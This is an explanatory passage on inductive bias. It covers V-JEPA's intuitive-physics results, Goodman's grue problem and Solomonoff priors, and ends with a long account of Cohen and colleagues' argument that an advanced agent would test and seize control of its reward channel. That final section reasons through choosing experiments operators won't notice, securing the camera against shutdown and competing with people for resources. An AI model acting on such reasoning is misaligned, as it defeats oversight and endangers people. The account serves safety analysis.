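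Three years later, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues at Meta (2025) reported in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that a network could do well without built-in objects. The network, V-JEPA, trains on videos with some blocks hidden. Its encoder turns the visible part into a representation, a long list of numbers, and its predictor uses this to predict the representation of the hidden blocks. Because the network never has to reproduce the picture itself, its representation can leave out unpredictable detail such as the exact movement of leaves.

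V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, two other test sets. On object permanence alone, a smaller version averaged 86%, 71% and 72% on the three sets, against 51%, 54% and 53% for untrained copies. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models from 2024, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when prompted to identify the impossible video. The smaller version of V-JEPA showed no reliable gain on solidity or collisions, although infants must expect objects to be solid if the rotating screen is to surprise them.

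Many psychologists hold that humans and other animals have innate systems for reasoning about objects, a view known as the core knowledge hypothesis. Garrido and colleagues argue that networks, at least, don't need such systems. In one experiment, training on only 128 hours of instructional video was enough for more than 70% accuracy on every property they considered.

The result did not carry over to harder scenes. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested networks on IntPhys 2, a newer test set with moving cameras, changing light and more natural ways of hiding things. V-JEPA 2, a successor trained on over a million hours of video, scored 52%, and three networks trained on far less scored between 50% and 54%. People score about 96%. A network that had learned to expect hidden things to persist in general should not fall to near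 chance because the camera moves.

### Losing the ball

Passing one of these tests shows that the impossible video caused more prediction error somewhere. Critics of the infant experiments asked whether longer looking was related to the hidden box at all, and researchers have begun to ask the same about the networks' errors.

In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared a network's error over the whole video with its error at those points. For one V-JEPA network partway through training, the two measures gave opposite results on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the network passed overall but failed at the violation, so the extra error that made it pass came from elsewhere in the video. In the other 24, it failed overall but passed at the violation.

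In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) directly examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts for a hidden region. They showed it a ball moving across a scene, then withheld the strip of picture along the ball's path. They compared the network's prediction for the strip with two complete versions of the scene, one in which the ball kept moving and one in which it had vanished. The prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes at first, but in none about a quarter of a second later. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 41% of scenes on average, whereas copying the last visible picture would have scored 97% or more.

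When most of the rest of the picture was also hidden, as in V-JEPA 2's own training, the same version of the network kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. Two other versions still lost track of it immediately.

The encoder gave the predictor some information about the hidden ball, but the predictor made almost no use of it. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, a simple classifier could still tell from the encoder's output for the box whether the ball was inside. Half a second after the box had closed, the same kind of classifier found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes.

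This version of V-JEPA 2 nevertheless scored 84% on IntPhys. Xie and Alanwar gave its predictor a little extra training on computer-generated scenes that had moving objects but taught nothing about containers. Its IntPhys score rose to between 88% and 92%, yet it still put the ball in the box in at most 18% of scenes. After 3,000 training steps on scenes in which a ball went into a box, that figure reached 100%. The IntPhys score is therefore a poor guide to whether a network keeps track of hidden objects, though the work covers mainly one family of networks and one style of computer-generated scene.

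*LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a network trained from pixels showed more surprise when objects jumped to random places in three simple environments. This tests whether the network predicts continuous motion, but not whether it keeps track of hidden objects, because a network could detect such a jump without doing so.

A robot that plans with a network that loses track of hidden objects could hit them. Its arm might swing through the space behind a cereal box because the network no longer predicts that a mug is standing there. Xie and Alanwar did not test the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes a robot's actions into account, so their results don't show whether it fails in the same way.

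### Built in or learned

PLATO and V-JEPA seem to support opposite answers. PLATO needed built-in objects to do well with the data it had, while V-JEPA passed some of the same kinds of test without them. V-JEPA's result shows only that built-in objects are not necessary for passing those tests. It does not show how infants acquire their expectation, because a network and an infant could acquire the same expectation in different ways.

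Su and her co-authors trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and this was the network that scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Xu and Cai trained their network on BabyView, a larger collection of the same sort, and it scored near 50% on the test videos made for PLATO and in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys. These results don't show that infants must have the expectation built in. Both collections start at six months, when the infants in the screen experiment would already have passed. They also contain much less than a child sees, and Su and colleagues point out that a child can compare what she sees with her own movements.

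Even if a network learns that hidden things persist, it needs earlier biases to do so. While a ball is behind a sofa, the video shows only the sofa, so a model in which the ball is still there and a model in which it is gone fit those frames equally well. Their predictions differ only when the ball is due to reappear. To learn anything general from the reappearances, the network has to generalize from one ball and sofa to others, and by the no-free-lunch argument the videos alone cannot justify that step.

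Some of V-JEPA's earlier bias comes from its architecture, which has one part to represent the scene and another to predict it. More of it comes from the prediction target. Garrido and his co-authors credit V-JEPA's success to predicting representations instead of pixels, but VideoMAEv2 also had different training data, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the target. The choice of videos also matters. V-JEPA scored close to chance on IntPhys when trained only on short clips of people handling objects, whereas instructional videos gave the best results of any single source.

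The pattern of gaps can affect which kind of persistence a network learns. Xie and Alanwar continued V-JEPA 2's training on videos of hands handling objects. In one version, each gap covered the same patch of the picture throughout the clip. The resulting network kept predicting a moving ball's motion for more than a second while the ball was hidden. Another version used a mixture of gaps, including some that opened partway through a clip and lasted until its end, and added a few computer-generated scenes with containers. That network also expected the ball to persist, but it mostly predicted that the ball had stopped where it was last visible.

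## Green and grue emeralds: simple in which language?

The driver preferred the model in which the car stays put to the one in which it vanishes on morning 101 because the first takes fewer bits to describe. But the number of bits depends on the language used for the description, so her reason depends on that language too. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour word.

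An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2040, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. If every emerald anyone has examined so far is green, then every one of them is also grue, because all the examinations took place before 2040. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well. But an emerald that a miner first digs up in 2041 will be green on the first model and blue on the second.

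Under the grue model, no stone changes colour. An emerald in a museum today is green and will still be green in 2041, because someone examined it before 2040. (Jewellers call a blue stone of the same mineral an aquamarine, so one could object that emeralds are green by definition. Goodman's argument works with any kind of stone that we can recognise by something other than its colour.) Model C of the car has the same form as the grue model, with morning 101 in place of 2040.

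Hume thought that habit leads us to expect patterns to continue. Goodman replied that we form habits from only some of the patterns we see. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to expect that the next piece will, but learning that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to expect that the next man is. Goodman called a word or phrase projectible if we can properly extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones, as we can with "conducts electricity". His new riddle of induction is the question of what makes "green" projectible and "grue" not.

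### A language in which green needs a date

An obvious reply is that "grue" is a trick word, because its definition contains a date and an "or". Goodman answered by adding a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before 2040 and green otherwise. The four words are related as follows:

| | Someone examines it before 2040 | Nobody examines it before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
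| Green things are | grue | bleen |
| Blue things are | bleen | grue |

Suppose Iris grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as her basic colour words. To explain "green" to her, we would have to say that a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2040, or if it is bleen and nobody does. In her language, "green" is the word that needs a date and an "or". If she and an English speaker both prefer the model with the shorter statement, she will expect blue emeralds after 2040 and the English speaker will expect green ones.

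The philosopher Richard Swinburne looked for a difference that does not depend on definitions. We can tell that a stone is green by looking at it, but to tell whether it is grue, we also have to know whether anyone examined it before 2040. Rudolf Carnap had earlier proposed, tentatively, that we may project properties that involve no particular time or place.

Swinburne's test picks out a real difference between the two words, at least for creatures with eyes like ours. An eye that responded directly to grueness would need access to the date and to each stone's history. But everything we know about eyes comes from before 2040, so to use the test for a forecast, we have to assume that eyes and light will work the same way afterwards. The same difficulty arises if we argue that chromium makes emeralds green regardless of the date. All our experiments on chromium also come from before 2040,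 so they fit a model in which it colours newly found stones blue from then on.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution was to look at which words people have used to make predictions. He called a word entrenched if people have often used it this way. "Green" is much more entrenched than "grue", which people have hardly ever used in predictions. When two conflicting models fit the evidence equally well, Goodman would reject the one whose words are less entrenched.

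Entrenchment separates green from grue as sensible people do, and Goodman thought we could ask for little more. He compared induction to deduction, where we accept a rule of logic because it agrees with the particular inferences we are willing to make. In 1984 he wrote that entrenchment makes categories right, and that it does not matter why some categories became entrenched rather than others.

The main objection is that entrenchment is a fact about people, so we have no reason to expect emeralds still underground to conform to it. The past success of "green" does not answer this objection, because every correct prediction that an emerald would be green was also a correct prediction that it would be grue. In Iris's community, where "grue" is the entrenched word, people following Goodman's rule would expect blue stones.

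It is also hard to say what has become entrenched. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. We cannot tell from her past sums which of the two she meant by "plus". Similarly, everything people have called "green" until now fits their having meant grue. We can tell from how often people have used the word that it is entrenched, but not which of the two meanings is.

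### Natural kinds

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connects the emeralds with another puzzle, from the philosopher Carl Hempel. A black raven is some evidence that all ravens are black. By the same reasoning, a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, is some evidence that all non-black things are non-ravens. But that statement is logically equivalent to "all ravens are black", so the leaf seems to be evidence for that too.

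Quine's answer to both puzzles is that only some words name kinds, groups of things that are really alike. Ravens form a kind, but non-ravens do not. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if all three are grue. He thought people have an "innate flair" for such kinds, which is why they generalize from some green stones to others without being taught to. In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he suggests that natural selection gave us this sense of similarity, to the extent that it fits the regularities of nature. Science then gradually replaces it with standards that depend on theories.

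Nobody has explained similarity and kinds without using one to define the other. Quine considers defining a kind as a set whose members are more like each other than any outsider is like all of them. Goodman had already found a counterexample, the set of all things that are red and round, red and wooden, or round and wooden. Any two members share at least one of the three features. An outsider has at most one, so it shares none with members that have only the other two. The set fits the definition, but nobody would call it a kind.

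Hacking (2007), in a later paper also called *Natural Kinds*, notes that Goodman preferred to speak of relevant kinds, which matter for one purpose or another. Biologists, for example, can classify animals by form and function, which puts dolphins near sharks, or by evolutionary history, which puts them near cows. Hacking adds that facts about nature can make a kind relevant. But if relevance always depends on a purpose, it gives us no general rule for separating words like "green" from words like "grue".

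Natural selection explains why people share a sense of similarity but, as in Ebtekar and colleagues' toy model of evolution, it cannot show that this sense will keep working. Before 2040, a creature that saw grue things as alike would make the same correct predictions about emeralds as its neighbours and leave just as many descendants.

### Solomonoff's weights

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of weighing models that needs no list of kinds. Each model is a program written in a universal language, one that can express any computation that any other programming language can. The learner writes its observations as a string of 0s and 1s and considers every program whose output begins with that string.

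The weights come from imagining that someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin, heads for 1 and tails for 0. The chance of producing a particular program of 10 bits is 1 in 2¹⁰, so the result is a simplicity prior over programs. *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the formula for the probability of a string *x*:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the language, *p* is a program and ℓ(*p*) is its length in bits. The star means that *x* may be followed by anything, so the sum runs over every program whose output starts with *x*. No program may be the beginning of a longer program, so the weights add up to at most 1.

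Emerald colors can be written as bits, with 1 for green and 0 for blue. For simplicity, this example assumes that only three programs produce output that starts with a hundred 1s. One is 10 bits long and prints 1 forever. The other two are 13 bits each and print 0 after the hundred 1s. The short program has eight times the weight of either long one, so the chance that the next emerald is green is 8/(8 + 1 + 1), or 80%. A green emerald would rule out both long programs.

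Solomonoff's method therefore follows Occam's razor and gives more weight to short programs, but it keeps the long ones too. *Algorithmic Information Theory* traces the idea of keeping them to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised retaining every explanation that agrees with what we observe.

Nobody can carry out the sum exactly. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify all of them. Sterkenburg explains why a cleverer method could not avoid this. By Putnam's argument, every learner we can run fails on some sequence that a program could predict. Solomonoff's learner comes to predict every such sequence, so we can't run it.

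### The invariance theorem

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents Solomonoff's prior as the solution to the old question of how to choose a prior. Yet the length of a program depends on the language, and Iris could choose a programming language in which "grue" is basic. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Let *L*ᵤ(*x*) be the length of the shortest description of *x* in one universal language *U*, and *L*ᵥ(*x*) its length in another, *V*. Then there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

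$$|L_U(x) - L_V(x)| \le c$$

The constant depends on the two languages but not on *x*. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) gives the proof. Since *V* is universal, we can write an interpreter in it, a program that runs programs written in *U*. If we put the interpreter in front of any *U* program, we get a *V* program that does the same thing. The shortest description in *V* is therefore longer than the shortest in *U* by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

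A fixed number of bits matters less as evidence builds up. Suppose two learners are comparing two models of emeralds. In the all-green model, every emerald is green. In the coin model, a fair coin toss decides whether each emerald is green or blue. Both models take 10 bits in the first learner's language. In the second learner's language, the coin model takes 10 bits and the all-green model takes 30. Each green emerald doubles the odds in favour of the all-green model, because that model gives it a probability of 1 and the coin model gives it a probability of one half.

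After five green emeralds, the first learner gives odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the all-green model, while the second gives 32,768 to 1 against it. They rank the models in opposite order, though they have seen the same stones and followed the same rule. After twenty emeralds, the second learner's odds are even. After forty, they are about a million to 1 in favour, and the two learners agree for practical purposes.

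There is no such gradual agreement about green and grue. Suppose the green model takes 10 bits in English and 22 in Iris's language, and the grue model takes 22 bits in English and 10 in hers. The English speaker gives odds of 4096 to 1 for green, and Iris gives the same odds for grue. No emerald examined before 2040 will change either speaker's odds, because both models give every such observation the same probability. If the first newly found emerald after the date is green, Iris gets about 12 bits of surprise and drops the grue model. She will have relied on that model until then, though she is wrong only once about this date.

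The constants for real programming languages can be much larger than in these examples, since an interpreter for one language written in another may well take thousands of bits. The theorem allows a switch of language to lengthen one model's description by *c* bits and shorten its rival's by *c*. If *c* is only 1,000, the prior odds between the two models could therefore change by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 600 digits.

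The theorem is more reassuring when the languages are chosen before the data are collected. If two learners fix their languages and then collect data that separate their models, they will eventually agree. But Muhlstein shows that if the data come first, however long the finite record, someone can find a language that puts any finite set of models that fit it in whatever order he likes.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that, for a short record, we can get any prediction we like by choosing a suitable language. It proposes putting prior knowledge before the record, in the extreme case all of science. Relevant evidence would then soon outweigh the 20 bits of the second learner above. But this would not help with Iris, because every scientific observation was also made before 2040.

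### Choosing the simplest language

Muhlstein argues that we can't settle the matter by choosing the simplest language, because any language comes out simplest when we use it to do the measuring. Iris's language is more complicated when measured in English, because we have to add definitions of "grue" and "bleen", but she has to add definitions of "green" and "blue" to describe English in hers. He concludes that no notion of simplicity is privileged.

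The argument shows that we cannot use description length to choose the language in which it is measured, but another standard might settle the choice. For instance, we might admit only languages that a machine with few parts could run. If such machines can all simulate one another with short interpreters, then description lengths differ little between them, and it hardly matters which machine we pick. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* regards the difficulty of agreeing on a formal definition of a "natural" machine as the major problem. To count parts, we must also decide what counts as one part, and our ideas about that come from the world we have observed so far. The standard may be sensible for us, but Iris could ask why she should accept it.

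A weak preference for short descriptions is unavoidable in any language. At most a thousand incompatible models can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. There are infinitely many models but only finitely many of each length, so beyond some length every model has a probability below 1/1,000. The same is true of any other positive threshold.

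This argument doesn't support green over grue. A learner could favour longer models over shorter ones up to a length of a trillion bits and still satisfy the requirement. Iris satisfies it too. The argument constrains only how a learner treats the infinitely many very long models, and the green and grue models are both short.

### Reasons for trusting simplicity

The most common defence of simplicity is that scientists have often preferred the simpler of two theories and later found it was the better choice. As a defence of induction in general, this is circular, because expecting that success to continue is itself an induction. Past success also gives no reason to prefer theories that are simple in English to theories that are simple in Iris's language when the two differ only after 2040, because both have the same record so far.

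Experience does count against some languages. A learner who began with a language that gives its shortest descriptions to worlds in which emeralds turn blue at random would have made many bad predictions by now, and one who divided her trust among several languages would have moved most of the trust she placed in this one to the others. We can therefore learn from experience which languages have worked well so far, but we can't use it to choose between languages whose favoured models have always made the same predictions.

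Another defence appeals to overfitting, which happens when a model fits the noise in its data. Suppose ten noisy measurements lie roughly along a straight line. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point exactly, but it will usually predict the next measurement worse than a line, which has only two, because the curve has fitted the noise as well as the trend. Statisticians penalize such flexibility in several ways, and the practice does not depend on any general faith in simplicity.

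But flexibility is a property of a family of models, and with the date fixed at 2040, neither the green model nor the grue model has anything to adjust. If we allow any date, the family of grue models is more flexible than the single green model. Iris can make the same argument in reverse, because in her language the green model is one member of the family "grue until some date and bleen afterwards", which is more flexible than the single grue model.

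The mathematical guarantees against overfitting also usually assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones, as they do when a coin toss decides which examples the learner sees. But an emerald first found after 2040 differs from every earlier one in its date of discovery, which the grue model uses to predict colour. Muhlstein says that we generally learn through experience whether such assumptions are reasonable, so they can guide our practice but cannot be the foundation of induction. If the assumption holds, the defence is sound and explains much of why simple models do well in statistics.

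The convergence theorems are mathematics, so they are not circular. In Sterkenburg's statement of the central one, a learner averages over a list of models and gives each a weight above zero. If one of those models truly generates the data, then with probability 1 the learner's predictions approach those of the true model. For Solomonoff's learner, the list contains every model a computer could run. Sterkenburg points out that expecting the true model to be on that list is also an inductive assumption, though a very broad one.

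A more cautious defence does not rely on the assumption. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that we can't show that induction will succeed, but we may be able to show that it succeeds if any method does. Solomonoff's learner comes close to this ideal. The bound on a learner's surprise implies that this learner can fall behind any given computable method by only a fixed number of bits in total.

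Neither result supports a preference for simplicity in particular. Both hold for any choice of nonzero weights, so they apply equally to Iris's prior and to one that gives more weight to 22-bit models than to 10-bit ones. They concern the long run or the total loss, and do not determine what to expect of the next emerald.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) identifies a further problem, a conflict between two defenses of the prior. Defenders answer the complaint that the prior depends on the language by saying that different versions converge as data come in. They also say that, although nobody can compute the prior, we can compute approximations. But computable approximations do not have the universal convergence on which the first defense relies.

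Short models are easier to remember, calculate with and check, so it makes sense to use them when nothing else separates the candidates. This defence from convenience does not depend on short models being more likely to be true, and it is not circular, although what is convenient for an English speaker may be awkward for Iris. But convenience is only a reason to work with a model, not a reason to expect its predictions to come true. Suppose a dealer can sign a contract today to deliver a thousand green emeralds from a mine that will open in 2041, with a heavy penalty for stones of any other colour. The fact that "green" is easier to say gives her no reason to expect that the stones will be green, so it cannot help her decide whether to sign.

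The dealer should sign if she finds the green model far more probable, as almost everyone does. Iris should refuse. On the view that Sterkenburg attributes to the "Bayesian establishment", both can be rational, because rationality requires coherent probabilities that change with the evidence in the right way, but no particular prior. Muhlstein similarly holds that all learning starts from a guess and that we can speak only of improving on it. The dealer's guess is much better informed than a random one, because she inherited much of it from earlier learners who had tested their guesses against the world, though none of them had tested it on an emerald first found after 2040.

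## The number on the box and the number the camera sees

The emerald dealer cannot find out today which model of the stones is right, but an agent learning what its reward depends on may be able to find out which of two models is right at any time by running an experiment. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would run the experiment and then stop pursuing what its designers wanted.

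The example begins with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is between 0 and 1 and is always correct. We want an agent to take actions that raise the number, so we have to get it into the computer that runs the agent. We point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

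Real measures, such as national income, leave out things we care about, and an agent could raise them while making the world worse. Cohen assumes this problem is solved to show that another one remains. He told Hear This Idea that he is not keen on the term "specification gaming", which people use when an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The term suggests that a more careful choice of reward would have prevented this, but nobody could choose a better number than the one on the box.

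Cohen argues that an agent told in words to make the world better would still need a rule for turning that sentence, along with everything it has observed, into a choice of action, and he says he has seen no convincing proposal for one. Today's language models follow written instructions, but developers train them to do so partly by rewarding good answers, and those rewards also have to reach a computer by some physical route.

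### Two models of one record

After thousands of steps, the agent has a record of actions, observations and rewards. In the distal model, its reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, its reward equals the number seen by the camera, which is closer than the box to the agent's own computation. The agent might also consider a model in which its reward equals the number that travels down the wire from the camera. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, all these numbers have matched at every step, so the models fit the record equally well.

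The agent can test the distal model against the proximal one with a sheet of paper. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet with "1" written on it in front of the lens. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. The camera sees 1, so the agent gets 1. Model D of the car and its rival also made different predictions once the driver intervened. In an ordinary garage, however, her test would have confirmed the model she already relied on, whereas the paper test refutes the model the designers were relying on.

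The experiment could not have had the other result, because the reward always reaches the agent through the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent." If we send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world pleases us, it may decide that the sending of the reward itself pleased us, and no observation can refute this.

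The distal model is false as an account of where the number comes from. More evidence normally helps a learner that holds a false model, but here the designers are better off if the agent never investigates.

### Forming hypotheses and testing them

Cohen needs six assumptions to argue that this ambiguity leads to a catastrophe. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game guessing what earns points and testing its guesses, then use the rest to score. An agent this good at guessing will think of the proximal model, since people have thought of it.

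The agent might still never try to find out which model is right. The second assumption is that it plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, so it will run a test if it is likely to gain more from the answer than it loses by testing.

Cohen has designed an idealised agent that breaks the second assumption. It keeps a set of plausible models that fit its record and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst outcome for it. If every plan looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would not hold up the sheet of paper, because at least one of its models would predict that something so new would end badly. Cohen had to build this caution in, and he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents without it.

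### The chess program

The third assumption is that the agent does not start out with a large inductive bias in favour of the distal model. The proximal model can be much less probable than the distal one, as long as it is probable enough to be worth testing. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of the argument in The Conversation, describes an agent without "strong innate convictions" about such details.

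Cohen expects this assumption to fail for a program that only plays chess. Its distal model is that reward comes from winning. Its proximal model is that there is a planet with a computer on it, that the computer simulates a chess game, and that reward comes when the computer records a win. The proximal model is far more complex because it describes a world the program otherwise doesn't need to represent.

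Suppose, for illustration, that the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to state and that a world with people, computers and cameras takes 100,000. The chess program's distal model needs only the rules. Its proximal model needs the world as well, so a simplicity prior would put the odds against it at about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1. The program would also have trouble testing which model is right, since it can only move pieces. It would have to find moves that led the people watching to give it reward without a win.

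An agent that manages a company's computers can't save those 100,000 bits, because whichever model of reward it holds, it has to predict what machines and people will do. Both models therefore contain the same description of the world and differ only in which part of it they pick out as the source of reward. If picking out the number on the box takes 20 bits and the number the camera sees takes 25, the odds against the proximal model are only 32 to 1.

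This is why Cohen expects the assumption to hold for the most useful agents. Many economically valuable jobs require an agent to understand the sort of equipment that carries its reward, and the proximal model then requires little extra. The same agent could have a strong bias towards the distal model in one setting and hardly any in another, depending on how it receives its reward and what else it has to know.

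The argument is weaker for neural networks than for learners with a simplicity prior. Nobody has shown that description length determines which model of its reward a large network learns. A network might fail to learn the proximal model for reasons unrelated to that model's complexity, or it might be strongly biased towards it.

### When a test is worth its cost

The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate how improbable the proximal model has to be before a rational agent leaves it untested. It does not come from Cohen's work.

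Let *p* be the probability that the agent gives to the proximal model, and let *g* be the extra reward per step that it could get by acting on that model if it is true. Let *H* be the number of steps it cares about and *c* the cost of the test. If the agent tests, it pays *c* for certain. With probability *p*, it then gains *g* at every step. Testing pays when

$$p\,g\,H > c$$

Suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step on average by improving the world and could earn 1 per step by controlling what the camera sees. Then *g* is 0.2. If it expects to act for 1,000,000 steps and the test costs 1, which is the most it can earn in a single step, the threshold is

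$$p = \frac{c}{gH} = \frac{1}{0.2 \times 1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{200{,}000}$$

The bias against the proximal model would have to reach about 17.6 bits to prevent the test, since 200,000 is about 2¹⁷·⁶. The company's agent had a bias of 5 bits, which gives the proximal model a probability of 1/33. For that agent, the test has an expected gain of about 6,000 and a loss of 1.

Doubling *H* halves the threshold, so the agent needs one more bit of bias to leave the model alone. An agent that plans for a trillion steps would need about 37.5 bits. For one that plans only five steps ahead, *gH* is 1, so the agent can't gain more from the test than it loses, even if it is certain of the proximal model.

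Cohen's fourth assumption is that the agent loses little by running the test. This fails for a short-sighted agent, because any experiment takes up a larger share of the time it cares about. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour would try to take over the world. But he adds that such an agent might be able to break the clock that ends the hour. Designers would then have to ask how long that would take, which is probably much less time than seizing power.

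A sheet of paper costs almost nothing, but the agent could lose a lot by holding one in front of the camera if anyone is watching. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the operators notice the test and switch the agent off for good. It would then lose the 0.8 per step that it already earns, so its expected loss from this risk is 8,000. The threshold rises from 1/200,000 to about 4%, and the 5-bit bias is now enough to prevent the test. Planning for more steps no longer makes much difference, because the possible loss grows along with the possible gain.

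In this example, good supervision makes up for most of the missing bias. But it only works against experiments the operators can notice. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent could usually find an experiment with little downside, and the more capable the agent, the harder it is to be sure that every experiment is risky for it.

### Securing the camera

Once the agent adopts the proximal model, it wants the camera to see a 1 for as long as possible. It could tape a sheet of paper over the lens, but its operators would take the sheet down or switch the agent off. An agent that cares about the distant future would therefore want to make sure nobody can interfere.

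The fifth assumption is that this is possible. Cohen thinks that if an agent can choose from a rich enough range of actions, some sequence of them would probably give it control of the world, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would find that sequence. The sixth is that such an agent would probably beat less capable opponents whenever winning is possible. Here the opponents are the people trying to stop it.

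Even an agent almost certain to keep its reward would prefer a one-in-ten-million chance of losing it to a one-in-a-million chance. More energy could always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so The Conversation describes a competition between people and the agent for every usable joule on Earth.

One of the podcast's hosts suggested that the agent would find it easier to alter its own memory so that the reward always read 1. Cohen replied that people would shut the agent down if they noticed, so it would still have to secure the computer. An agent that models reward as the number in a memory cell would therefore build the same defenses around a different object.

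The fifth and sixth assumptions determine how much harm the wrong inductive bias can do, though they aren't about inductive bias themselves. If people could always stop the agent, its discovery would be a nuisance, and it would have little to gain from acting on the proximal model. Cohen doubts that his argument applies to agents too weak to take over, because they would expect to be switched off if they did anything that looked bad. He has also proposed a way to break the fifth assumption. The agent and a human operator work in a sealed room, and the agent cares only about reward it receives before the door opens. It might manipulate the operator into giving it high marks, but it would have no reason to influence what happens after the door opens.

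Cohen thinks the catastrophe is likely in practice, which requires all six assumptions to hold for some agent that people build. The fifth is especially hard to check, because nobody has observed an agent capable of taking over the world.

### Building in a bias

The argument depends on the agent taking the proximal model seriously, so designers could try to make that model look absurd to it. One of the hosts suggested holding sheets of paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those readings don't count.

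The message that a reading doesn't count also has to reach the computer, perhaps through a button. The agent can then revise the proximal model so that reward is the number the camera sees, except when someone presses the button. The revised model fits the new data as well as the unchanged distal model does, but it is longer than before. Cohen thinks designers might be able to repeat such moves until the agent has a huge inductive bias against the proximal model, and he would like people to study whether this is reasonable.

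The illustration is somewhat encouraging because the bias needed grows slowly. An agent that acts for a million times as many steps needs only about 20 more bits. But the training examples may add fewer bits than they seem to. Once the agent has the clause about the button, that clause covers the thousandth marked reading as well as the first. To lengthen the proximal model again, the designers have to find a kind of exception that the existing clause does not cover.

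An accident could also overcome a built-in bias. Suppose the designers achieve a bias of 20 bits, so that the proximal model starts with a probability of about one in a million and testing is not worthwhile. Then glare on the lens makes the camera read 0.8 while the box displays 0.3. The agent notices the difference because it has another view of the box, so it gets the evidence an experiment would have provided without running one. If the distal model gives such a misreading a probability of one in a thousand, the accident multiplies the odds in favour of the proximal model by about 1,000. This raises the proximal model's probability to about one in a thousand, which is 200 times the threshold for testing.

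If the agent gave the proximal model a prior of zero, no accident could raise its probability. The agent would have to explain the glare some other way, perhaps by concluding that the box had briefly displayed 0.8, much as a driver who ruled out vanishing cars would conclude that a missing car had been stolen. It would keep pursuing the number on the box but might form false beliefs about what the box displays.

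If the bias did hold, the agent would be convinced of the distal model and would try to make the world better, as its designers wanted, because the number on the box always accurately reflects how good the world is. Cohen allows that the agent might still seek power to make sure things go well. If a real person reported her satisfaction in place of the box, an agent convinced of the distal model would have to consider that she might not be satisfied if it took over the world.

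### Learning from human actions

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent gets no reward signal and has to infer what to pursue from people's behaviour. Suppose such an agent has recordings of a woman making tea. The obvious model is that she wanted tea, but her actions also reliably put a recording of a person making tea onto the agent's computer. If the agent concludes that the recording was her goal, it will try to keep human-like actions appearing in its records, whether or not anyone gets tea.

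Cohen considers this the same ambiguity in another form. On the distal model, people act to bring about things that are good for them, while on the proximal model, they act so that the machine records human-like behaviour. Both models fit the recordings equally well, and the agent again has a reason to find out which is right, though the test would differ somewhat.

He adds that an agent may be more likely to dismiss the proximal model in this case. That seems reasonable for recordings of ordinary life, since people made tea long before anyone recorded them, but less so for recordings that a company has paid people to make. An actor hired to demonstrate tea-making for a robot is trying to get a good recording onto a computer, and she may not want the tea.

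### Does training make an agent want reward?

The agent described so far tries to get reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner objects that most reinforcement learning does not produce agents like this. His slogan, which a host of Hear This Idea put to Cohen, is that reward is not the optimization target. When engineers train a neural network with reward, a separate program adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. This happens even if the network has no concept of reward.

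The host compared this to breeding dogs. A breeder watches ten puppies from a litter attempt a trick, breeds from the best one, and does the same with each new litter. The later dogs may do the trick very well, but none of them has learned that the breeder was selecting for it or has any reason to care.

Even if the objection is right, the network won't necessarily pursue the number on the box. Training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded actions. A network that pursued the box's number, one that pursued the camera's number and one with a habit that happened to raise both would all have received the same reward, so which of them training produces again depends on inductive bias.

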